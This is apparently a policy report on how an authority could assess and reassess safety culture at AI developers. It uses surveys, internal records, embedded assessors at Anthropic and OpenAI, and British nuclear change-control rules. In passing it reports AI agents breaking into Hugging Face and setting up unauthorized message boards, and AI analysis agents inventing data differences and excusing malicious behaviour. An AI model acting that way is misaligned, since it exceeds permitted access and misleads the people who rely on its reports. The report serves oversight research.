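Two assessors could probably finish the 16 interviews that ONR suggests in little more than a week, so most of the delay comes from arranging access, analysis, drafting and the company's review of the draft. Assessors could report some findings sooner by briefing the authority on each department as they finish there, giving the date of the evidence, and writing the full report afterwards. The authority would have to accept that some early findings will turn out to be wrong.

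### Short surveys and the people who answer them

A 15-item survey can produce a score within days, and a developer can repeat it every few months. But a change in the score, or the lack of one, is hard to interpret.

Suppose that 100 people answer a survey and average 4.0 out of 5. A year later, 50 of them have left and been replaced. The 50 who stayed all give lower scores than before and now average 3.6, while the newcomers average 4.4. The overall average is still 4.0, so a manager who looks only at that number would conclude that nothing had changed.

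The newcomers may be right that things are good, or they may not have tried to delay a release yet. Either way, the developer needs to know that everyone who can compare this year with last year thinks safety has got worse. It can find out by reporting stayers, leavers and newcomers separately.

The old scores of people who left matter because they show the starting point of those who stayed. These invented cases all have an overall average of 4.0 in both years and identical results in the second survey.

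| What happened | Stayers, first survey | Leavers, first survey | Stayers, second survey | Newcomers, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers lost some confidence | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Stayers lost a lot of confidence | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Stayers' average didn't change | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

In the third case, the developer lost its most confident staff and hired equally confident replacements, while the employees who stayed were as doubtful as ever. This calls for a different response from the second case, where something seems to have gone badly wrong during the year.

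The same split works for groups of any size. Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' averages in the two surveys, L₁ the leavers' average in the first and N₂ the newcomers' average in the second. If stayers make up a fraction p of the first group of respondents and q of the second, then:

change in the overall average = q(S₂ − S₁) + (1 − q)(N₂ − S₁) − (1 − p)(L₁ − S₁)

The first term is the change among stayers, the people who answered twice. The second is the effect of adding newcomers whose answers differ from the stayers' first answers, and the third is the effect of losing people whose answers differed from those same first answers. In the original example, the terms are −0.2, +0.2 and 0.

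The formula assumes that everyone answers. People who still work at the developer but don't answer the second survey belong in a fourth group, and the report should give that group's size and its average score on the first survey. If mostly people who gave low scores stop answering, the stayers will look more satisfied than they are.

Frequent surveys make the comparison easier because more people answer two in a row. Under OpenAI's reported hiring plan, with 15% attrition, only about half the staff could answer two surveys nine months apart. If the surveys were three months apart and hiring were steady, about 79% could answer both.

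### Fatigue, careless answers and fear

Surveying people every few months may make them stop thinking about their answers. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) looked for signs of this in 110,014 questionnaires that US naval aircrew completed between 2000 and 2009. The survey had 61 items, and from 2004 the Navy required squadrons to complete it twice a year.

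In 8% of the questionnaires, the respondent gave the same rating to all 52 items in the analysis, and in another 25%, they used only two of the five ratings. Respondents gave their most common rating to about 36 items in 2000 and more than 40 in 2009. Among people who finished within ten minutes, 49% gave the same rating to at least 45 items, compared with 28% of those who took longer.

Some of those people may have read quickly and been satisfied with everything. The Navy also made the survey compulsory during this period, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the problem came from repetition. The trend is still a good reason not to force staff to answer, because people who would have ignored a voluntary survey may click through a compulsory one, which raises the response rate but makes the data worse.

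Careless answers can make a real change look smaller. Suppose 30% of staff tick 4 for every question without reading it, and the average among the rest falls from 4.0 to 3.5. The overall average falls only to 3.65, so the measured drop is 30% smaller than the drop among staff who read the questions.

A common check for respondents who aren't reading, which doesn't work well, is to include a few statements worded in the opposite direction, such as one saying that leaders let people cut corners. In the Navy data, five such items accounted for 9% of the answers but 34% of the most negative ratings, which O'Connor and colleagues attributed at least partly to confusion. Recording how long people take and asking the same plain question twice are safer checks.

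A developer could also divide its staff into three groups and survey one group each month. Everyone would get 15 questions a quarter, and the assessor would have fresh answers every month. But staff need to see that someone uses the results. Squadron commanders didn't have to share their survey results, and people who never hear what came of a survey have little reason to answer the next one carefully.

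Surveys that developers already run may be of limited use. METR (2026) reviewed a survey about model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. The survey wasn't about safety climate, but the same problems would weaken a safety climate survey.

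Separating stayers from newcomers makes it easier to identify people in small teams. For example, a report might give an average of 3.80 for a safety team of 12 and an average of 3.90 for the 11 who have been there for more than a year. Anyone who reads it, including the newcomer's manager, can work out that the unhappy person is the newcomer, whose score was about 2.70, because 12 × 3.80 − 11 × 3.90 = 2.70.

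Complete anonymity would prevent this but would also make the comparison impossible. O'Connor and colleagues couldn't link anyone's repeated answers, so they had to treat each questionnaire as coming from a different person. An outside body that holds the linking codes can connect those answers and still protect respondents, provided that it never publishes two figures whose difference reveals a small group's results. It could combine several safety teams before splitting the results by tenure, or interview the members of a 12-person team instead of scoring it.

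Staff may still not believe the promise of confidentiality. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, an employee there might reasonably wonder who could see their answers to a survey about how safe it is to object. The assessor can't tell from a high score whether a team is contented or frightened, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on what people are willing to say.

### Records that the developer already keeps

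An assessor can answer some questions within days by using a developer's records of concerns, exceptions to its rules and exit interviews. These records also cover the period before the assessor arrived, which no new survey can do.

Exceptions are especially useful because they show when safety conflicted with something else. Suppose a developer requires ten days of testing before each release, but granted exceptions for four of its 20 releases in the spring and 11 of its 20 in the autumn. The developer may be under more pressure to launch, or the ten-day rule may make no sense for the minor updates it now releases. The assessor would check who approved each exception, what reason they gave and whether they set any conditions. If a new manager approved nine of the 11 without comment, the assessor would interview that manager first.

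Counts like these are easy to game once a licence depends on them. The developer could cut the required testing to five days and never need another exception. Its managers could also encourage staff to log trivial concerns and close them quickly, which would make the company look open and responsive. An assessor should read a random sample of the records instead of relying on the totals, and check whether the rules or the logging system changed during the period.

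Employees have reasons to be polite in exit interviews, since they may want a reference or still hold shares in the company. An outside body could interview them again six months later.

Internal messages contain far more evidence than any of these, and can reveal something about culture. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 10.24 million emails at a mid-sized technology company. The researchers used a model to compare the style of the emails each employee sent with the style of those they received, and treated a close match as a sign that the person fitted in. The company was less likely to dismiss employees who adapted quickly after joining, and a later fall in someone's fit tended to come before a resignation.

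*Duality in Diversity* (Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020) used anonymous reviews from the website Glassdoor by employees of nearly 500 listed companies. Companies whose employees described the culture in very different terms tended to be less profitable.

Both measures were related to outcomes that mattered outside the text, which many culture surveys can't show. But neither study tested its measure against safety decisions or incidents. An engineer who writes just like her colleagues might belong to a careful team or a reckless one. Posting on Glassdoor is also voluntary, so a 12-person safety team would probably have reviews from only one or two people, if any.

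To measure safety culture from messages, researchers would first need trained readers to rate a sample of discussions in which a test or a concern conflicted with a deadline. They could then check whether software gave similar ratings to discussions it hadn't seen. Even if it did, people would need to check its results. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 discussions contain a concern that a manager dismissed. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 585 discussions, of which only 90, or about 15%, would contain a dismissed concern.

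The software would also need regular retesting at a company that is changing fast, because new staff bring new jargon and AI agents may write many of the messages. Researchers would have to remove machine-written text first, since an agent's cheerful note that all tests have passed is not evidence of how much employees care about safety.

AI systems can read such an archive much faster than people, but they make mistakes that are hard to spot. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so they described malicious behaviour too charitably.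 If AI systems read managers' messages in the same way, they might accept excuses for rushed tests too readily.

Privacy is the strongest objection to analyzing staff messages, which include medical problems, legal advice and complaints about colleagues. An outside body could run the analysis on the developer's own computers, take away only totals for large groups, and ask permission before reading an identifiable conversation. That would protect staff to some extent, but if they know that software scores their messages for attitudes to safety, some will still write what they think will score well and have their real arguments by phone.

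### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders who work inside a developer can ask about what the records leave out, and they can report quickly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident took four weeks from start to publication. OpenAI and METR agreed the terms on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and the investigators started that evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 15 August for two more days each time. They published on 26 August, ten days after their last visit.

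The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received another 1,196, some of them duplicates, for the final visit. They learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. A report written after the first two days, without the extra visits, would have come nearly four weeks sooner but rested on much less evidence.

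The investigation was also quick because its scope was narrow. It covered seven questions about what the agents had done and why, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, mainly to understand the agents' behaviour and the data.

Several researchers on staff told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. The researchers may have realized this only in hindsight. But if anyone noticed in May, a culture assessor would want to know whom they told and what that person did about it, which the seven questions didn't cover.

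OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR reported that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Having an authority appoint the assessors would remove much of that pressure, because the developer couldn't decide whether to invite them back.

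### METR at Anthropic

The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 last longer than six days. They assess models, safeguards and risk practices, but were not designed to assess safety culture.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders the most freedom. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover.

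METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report on those terms.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

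Another is scale. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell sells security services, so he may have an interest in more auditing, but the staffing ratio supports his claim. At a company of 5,300 people, each of the six METR employees would have to cover almost 900 staff, not counting AI agents.

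### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access to staff.

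| Assessor | Team or length | What it will assess | Notable limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names | Mowshowitz; UA.News |
| METR | One training run, the largest of its kind at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed | Mowshowitz |
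| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |
| Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Training runs, including how to find and fix unwanted behaviour | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Its full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redactions. Some of the people who oversee OpenAI will therefore see any findings it withholds from the public.

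Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

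That rule makes sense for claims about models, since an engineer may misremember which version failed a test and OpenAI can check. But it would seriously obstruct a culture assessment. Suppose three testers tell an assessor that they no longer report certain problems because their manager gets angry. There may be no log to confirm this independently, so publication would depend on the employer agreeing that its staff are afraid.

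Approved lists of interviewees cause a similar problem even if the company isn't trying to hide anything. If 20 of a developer's 200 safety staff have seen a manager overrule a serious concern, an assessor who interviews 16 staff at random has about an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer instead picks the 16 who know the model best, the assessor will interview a witness only if one of those 16 happened to be present.

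NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before the employee could discuss a concern about the company in any depth.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' published terms support much of the criticism. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that in his last week he saw outside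 auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. Both options improve on a fixed list, but OpenAI would still know who had talked to the assessors.

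### How much of this is a culture assessment

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a culture assessment. Its remit includes the company's safety practices as well as its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR compares what Anthropic promised to do before a release with what it did, it would have the same kind of evidence about culture that nuclear assessors get from meeting minutes and observation. If METR's staff are present when a test result threatens a launch date, they could also see how people react.

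It would still be only part of an assessment. METR specializes in testing AI models, while ONR expects a culture assessment to involve people trained in organizational psychology. Staff can also follow all of a company's written procedures while privately thinking they are a waste of time, and checking the procedures wouldn't reveal that.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A longer assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 would come closer to doing so. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. An assessor who could see several of those decisions, including any in which managers released a model despite a poor result, would learn something about OpenAI's priorities.

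California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state attorney general's allegation that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The four firms assessing OpenAI's models may find evidence of dangerous behaviour in them, but their current projects aren't designed to establish whether the allegation about its culture is true.

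Private interviews would bring embedded work much closer to a culture assessment. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow them, along with timely publication and openness about limits on access and redactions. An interview is private only if the employer doesn't learn who took part or what they said, and Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR doesn't by itself guarantee either. Assessors would need to choose some interviewees at random, meet them away from their desks, and be free to publish what several people told them without asking the company to confirm it.

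There may not be enough people to do this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the nonprofit is struggling to hire enough researchers. But interviewing staff about safety takes different skills from testing a model, so a developer or authority could add two organizational psychologists to an embedded team without taking anyone from the technical work. The psychologists could hold a few private interviews each week and send the authority a dated note as soon as several people described the same problem.

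## Setting the interval and the events that trigger a new assessment

An authority can work out how old its newest finding will be from the reporting delay and the assessment interval.

### The age of the newest finding

If the reporting delay is L and the assessment interval is T, the evidence behind a finding is L old when the finding arrives and L + T old when the next one arrives. If the authority's decisions fall at random times, the evidence is L + T/2 old on average. With a four-month delay and an assessment every 24 months, the authority's latest evidence is between four and 28 months old, and 16 months old on average.

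The last column of this table uses the illustrative model of an ageing finding, at its fastest rate of culture change.

| Full assessment every | Reporting delay | Age of the newest finding | Average age | Chance that a finding of average age is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 months | 4 to 64 months | 34 months | 51% |
| 24 months | 4 months | 4 to 28 months | 16 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 to 16 months | 10 months | 63% |
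| 6 months | 4 months | 4 to 10 months | 7 months | 67% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 4 to 6 months | 5 months | 71% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 to 3 months | 2 months | 79% |

At that rate, a finding stays valid for 3.4 months if the authority needs 75% confidence. With a four-month delay, every finding would expire before it arrived, however often the assessors came. To have a valid finding at all times, the authority would need to keep the delay plus the interval (L + T) to 3.4 months or less. Cutting the delay to three months would leave an interval of about 12 days, so seven or eight assessments would be under way at once. Even if assessors could report within a month, they would have to start a full assessment every 2.4 months, or five a year, and staff would soon tire of the questionnaires.

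If the culture changes at the model's slowest rate, a 28-month-old finding still has a 76% chance of being right, so an assessment every two years would be enough. But the authority doesn't know how fast a given developer's culture changes, and more frequent full assessments can't protect it if the culture changes at the fastest rate. It could instead try to control the changes that make findings go out of date, or at least hear about them early, as British nuclear regulators have done since 1999.

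### Licence condition 36

Every nuclear site licence in Britain has a set of standard conditions. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the regulator added condition 36 to every licence in August 1999, when nuclear companies were under pressure to cut staff and layers of management.

ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide updated in April 2026, gives the full text. The operator must provide enough money and staff, control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, grade each change by its importance to safety, and document why the change is safe. ONR can require the operator to submit its procedure for approval. It can also order the operator to halt a change, which then can't restart without ONR's consent.

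The operator judges each change against its organizational baseline, a record of the posts, skills and staff numbers it needs to work safely. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) explains that this record includes people who don't work directly on a reactor, such as those who write safety documents or oversee contractors. The people assigned to each role must have the skill and time to do it, after allowing for leave, training and sickness. ONR also expects the baseline to include whoever assesses the operator's safety culture.

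An AI developer's baseline might list the people who can hold up a release, the testers for each type of risk, and the staff who check what AI agents have done. If one engineer had three of these roles, the baseline would show that her departure would leave three gaps. The developer would also have to justify the number of people in each role. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) tells inspectors to check that the operator hasn't simply presumed its existing structure to be adequate, as a developer would if it said it needed 12 testers because it already had 12.

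Operators usually sort proposed changes into four categories. The examples here are ONR's, which it offers as illustrations.

| Category | Effect on safety if the change goes badly | Examples | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, possibly beyond the site | A merger; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | Get ONR's formal agreement first |
| 2 | Significant, across much of a site | A change to a whole department; a significant cut to a safety team | Notify ONR in writing at least 20 working days ahead |
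| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | A small cut to a team; moving responsibilities between departments | Enter it in a register that ONR can sample |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Enter it in the register |

The operator has to grade a change as if its planned precautions didn't exist. A developer that wanted to move its testers into the research department and appoint an independent adviser to protect them would grade the move as if there were no adviser. If a change falls between two categories, ONR expects the operator to choose the higher one. It also warns operators against "salami slicing", which means splitting a major change into small ones and treating each separately.

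For changes in the top two categories, the operator assesses the risks of both the new arrangement and the transition to it. ONR says an adequate assessment often depends on consulting the affected staff, who may be the only people who know what their jobs involve. The operator then chooses indicators that could reveal trouble before an accident happens, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs. If the possible consequences are serious, the operator may need to remain able to reverse the change for a while.

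ONR expects to use its power to halt a change only rarely. Most of its control comes from procedures in which the operator promises not to proceed without ONR's agreement. ONR calls these "derived" powers and says they have no formal legal basis. A developer could therefore make a similar promise to an outside assessor without a licensing regime. The promise would be weaker than a British operator's, because no regulator could step in if the developer broke it.

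Condition 36 mainly protects an operator's capability, though ONR also wants operators to consider how a change affects culture and morale. An assessor might correctly conclude that a merged safety team has enough qualified people but miss that they have become reluctant to object to a launch, so an authority would still need some evidence about culture after the change.

### British Energy's staff cuts

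The British government privatized British Energy, a nuclear power company, in 1996. Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, quotes a minister as saying the company had since shed just over 1,000 jobs. In 1999 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, audited the company to find out whether it could still meet its responsibilities with fewer people.

The inspectorate was part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to HSE, a main team of eleven nuclear inspectors started at one of British Energy's two licensed companies in March, moved to the other in April, and visited key contractors in May. The power stations were operating within acceptable safety limits at the time, but the inspectorate told Nuclear Engineering International that it had to anticipate falling standards and could not "afford to wait until it is too late."

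HSE published the audit on 27 January 2000, according to Hansard, about ten months after the work began. It contained 103 recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* quotes the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, as saying the inspectorate would not approve further cuts in safety-related staff until British Energy had satisfactorily dealt with the findings. According to the article, that was unlikely before well into 2002.

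A ten-month delay would be a serious problem for a finding about a fast-changing AI developer. It mattered less at British Energy, because the refusal to allow more cuts stopped the company from changing much more after the inspection. An authority can keep a finding accurate for longer by restricting changes to the part of the organization it describes.

A developer may need years to act on an assessment's findings. At Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, an audit in September 1998 made 143 recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that two years later the operator had fully closed nine of them, and another 51, mostly about management and safety culture, were still awaiting closure or a final review. If Anthropic kept growing at its average pace for two years, at most 14% of its staff at the end would have been there at the start.

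A power to halt changes also applies only to decisions the company makes. The inspectorate could refuse to approve a redundancy programme, but no regulator can stop a head of safety from resigning.

### Organizations that are meant to grow

Frontier AI developers are hiring, unlike British Energy, which was shrinking. ONR accepts that a company building its first power station may not be "right first time" and wants the company's procedure for controlling change to be flexible enough to help it develop. But ONR wants to see the procedure working for about 12 months before deciding on a licence. For organizations whose staffing changes a lot, ONR suggests staged staffing plans with points at which the operator must stop and check that it is ready to continue.

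An AI developer could agree to pause hiring each time its staff had grown by a quarter, and to resume only after showing that testing, monitoring and training had kept up. At Anthropic's average pace of growth, this would happen about every 2.7 months. A slow check would also delay hiring for the safety teams, so it would need to be quick, perhaps a comparison of the baseline with the payroll.

Britain's financial regulators have more experience with fast growth. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, published a separate policy for new and growing banks in 2021. It expects these banks to improve their controls as they expand and to have a plan for closing down in an orderly way. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms behave, runs a programme of closer oversight for newly authorized and fast-growing firms, even if they have done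 nothing wrong.

Regulators can also restrict a company's growth, but they need to check that it complies. Starling Bank grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2021 it agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls on financial crime. It opened more than 54,000 such accounts anyway, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it about £29 million in 2024.

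An authority overseeing AI developers could set each one's assessment interval by its pace of change. It might, for example, reassess a developer whenever the share of current staff who were there at the last assessment fell to 75%. A nuclear plant of constant size that replaced 7% of its staff each year would reach that level after about four years. OpenAI would reach it in 3.7 months under its reported hiring plan, assuming 15% attrition, and Anthropic would reach it in 3.5 months at its average growth rate, even if nobody left. Those periods are too short for a full assessment, so a low share would work better as a trigger for a smaller check.

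### A trigger list for an AI developer

That check is one response to a reassessment trigger, an event that requires the assessor to look again before the next planned assessment. No one has tested the thresholds in this draft list, and an authority would have to adjust them with experience.

| Trigger | Proposed threshold | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a named safety leader | Anyone in about ten listed roles leaves or changes job, or a role stays vacant for 30 days | Interview the person who left and their deputies |
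| Safety team dissolved or moved | The team's work ends, goes to other teams, or comes under a different executive | Compare who could delay a release before and after |
| Low remaining share | Below 75%, for all staff or for safety staff, since the last evidence | Run a short survey that separates newcomers from stayers |
| Safety rule weakened | The developer relaxes a commitment on testing, release or pausing, or exempts a model from it | Compare the texts, and ask staff which rule they think applies |
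| Serious incident | A model or agent harms outsiders or enters a system without permission | Find out who knew of the risk beforehand and what they did |

The first trigger is stricter than nuclear practice. ONR doesn't normally treat the like-for-like replacement of one person by another as an organizational change unless several changes affect the same area. Other rules already require the newcomer to be competent. But a single replacement can matter to a finding about culture, because two equally qualified heads of safety may react very differently to a tester who asks for another week.

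A first check should take about two weeks. If part of the finding no longer seems to hold, the assessors would spend about two months reassessing that part. If several parts look doubtful, they would bring forward the next full assessment.

The developer would have to report unplanned events within a few days and planned changes before they happen. OpenAI hasn't always announced a change of safety leader promptly, so assessors who relied on the news could lose much of a short validity period before they started. Requiring 20 working days' notice, as ONR does for Category 2 changes, would give assessors time to survey a team before it moved.

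### How triggers lengthen the validity period

In the illustrative model, the culture changes 0.05 times a month on average at the fastest rate. If a good list of triggers catches 80% of those changes and the assessors respond at once, only 0.01 changes a month go unnoticed. The time until a finding falls to 75% is 0.168 divided by the rate of unnoticed changes, so it rises from 3.4 months to about 17, provided no trigger has fired since the assessors collected the evidence.

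| Share of culture changes that triggers catch | Unnoticed changes per month | Validity period | Longest assessment interval with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 3.4 months | Not possible |
| 50% | 0.025 | 6.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 80% | 0.01 | 17 months | 13 months |
| 90% | 0.005 | 34 months | 30 months |

If triggers catch 80% of changes, a full assessment once a year would be enough, even with a four-month delay. The authority would still need one every 2.7 months if triggers caught 50%, so the case for them depends heavily on how many changes they catch.

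Nobody knows what share of culture changes at any AI developer are preceded by a trigger. An authority could estimate it by checking, each time a full assessment found that the culture had changed, whether a trigger had occurred since the previous assessment. A reliable estimate would take years. If triggers had preceded eight of the first ten changes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would put the validity period between six months and about 11 years.

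The estimate could also make a bad list of triggers look good. Triggers that fired every week would precede every culture change, including unrelated ones, so the authority would need to record how often they fired without any change in the culture.

### The list applied to OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's public record from February to October 2026 can at least show how often the triggers would prompt a new assessment. Suppose assessors had collected their evidence in January, when the company had about 4,000 staff.

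| 2026 | Event | Does a trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team | Yes, team dissolved |
| February | Dylan Scandinaro becomes head of Preparedness | No, he fills a vacancy |
| May | Aleksander Madry leaves the company | No, he had left his safety post in 2024 |
| About May | The remaining share since January falls below 75% (estimate, based on the reported hiring plan and 15% attrition) | Yes, low remaining share |
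| July | Johannes Heidecke's exit becomes public, and safety teams move under Mia Glaese | Yes, leader lost and teams moved |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, serious incident |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal, chair of the Safety Advisory Group, leaves | Yes, leader lost |
| End of July | Separate research leaders take over parts of the Preparedness work | Yes, team's work divided |
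| August | The press reports the exits of Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar | Only if their roles are on the list |
| October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | No |
| October | David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports, resigns | Only if his role is on the list |
| October | Madry returns to work on safety | No |

A two-month reassessment that began in mid-February would have finished in April, before the next trigger. One that began in May might not have finished in time. Heidecke's exit became public on 11 July and the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so whether the reassessment finished in time would depend on a few days' difference in when the remaining share crossed the threshold.

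A reassessment that began on 11 July would have been out of date before it could finish in September, because by then Agarwal had left, OpenAI had divided up the Preparedness work and the press had reported two more exits. If the assessors had started again after each event, the August exits would have delayed their report until October, when the dismissals happened. A complete record of incidents at OpenAI would probably add triggers to the table and shorten the gaps further.

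The assessors would do better to treat events that come close together as one change. For large reorganizations, ONR similarly recommends that the operator first describe how all the parts affect one another and then justify each part separately. In July, the assessors could have covered all of these events together by asking who at OpenAI could now delay a release and whether staff believed that person would. They could have accepted new events for the first month, left later ones to the next check, and dated each piece of evidence separately.

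The dismissal of three researchers in October may have affected OpenAI's culture more than any other event, but it would not have triggered a new assessment under this list. None of the three held a leadership post that such a list would normally include, though they say their former colleagues became afraid. An authority should add a sixth trigger for the dismissal of anyone in a safety job. The list also leaves out arrivals, such as those of Scandinaro and Madry, who could each have changed how their teams worked. The first trigger should therefore cover any change in who holds a listed role.

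The table contains no weakened rule, but that trigger would have fired at Anthropic in February, when the company dropped its pledge to pause.

This test shows how often the list would trigger a new assessment. It doesn't show how many culture changes the list would catch, because no one has established which of these events changed OpenAI's culture. Anyone who drafts such a list now also knows what happened at OpenAI, so a fairer test would finalize the list first and then apply it to a developer whose history the drafters hadn't studied.

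### Objections to triggers

Triggers that fire this often could use up the assessors' time and lead everyone to ignore them. Short first checks would save time, since half a dozen interviews may be enough to show that a new team leader has kept the old arrangements. Raising the thresholds would also help, but the triggers would then miss more culture changes. If they caught 50% of changes instead of 80%, the validity period in the model would fall from 17 months to 6.7. And if triggers fire every month, the developer never goes long enough without one for the 17-month figure to apply. The authority would then have to rely mainly on the latest checks, with the full finding as background.

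Triggers can also penalize changes that improve safety. If a developer expands its safety staff from 100 to 140 and nobody leaves, the share who were there at the last assessment falls to 71% and a trigger fires. A short survey of the new staff is a reasonable response, but a two-month investigation would punish the company for hiring them. It would also punish a company for merging two weak teams into a strong one. An authority could reduce the penalty by assessing less extensively when a developer gives notice of a change and explains it, and more extensively when the authority learns of the change from the press.

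Incidents are harder to use as triggers, because a developer that reports one brings an assessment on itself. The authority would have to make hiding an incident worse for the developer than reporting it, for example by starting a full assessment whenever it learns of a serious incident that the developer had kept quiet about. Even then, a manager who thinks nobody will find out might hide one.

A developer might also avoid a trigger by renaming a team. In the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, a trigger based on whether the team still existed would have left assessors arguing about a name. ONR distinguishes a post, which is a position on the organization chart, from a role, which is a specific responsibility. Triggers should refer to roles, such as deciding whether a model's biological risks are low enough for release. A new assessment is then required if that responsibility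 passes to someone else, whatever the company calls the team.

A register of changes would help to reveal when small changes add up to a large one. OpenAI closed or divided up four safety teams between May 2024 and July 2026. Each change affected a small part of the company and may have had a good reason. Someone who had to approve the fourth change, and saw the first three listed beside it, would at least ask about their combined effect.

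The most serious weakness of thresholds is that gradual change may never cross them. Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, agreed in 2021 to cut its staff from 11,600 to 9,100 over ten years. Dunton (2024), in *NAO*, reports that Sellafield's management dropped the plan because of safety fears. Spread evenly, the cuts would have removed 250 jobs a year, or about 2% of the staff. Each year's cut could have looked minor, although the total was more than a fifth. ONR therefore wants operators to regularly review the combined effect of all their changes, as well as each change when it happens.

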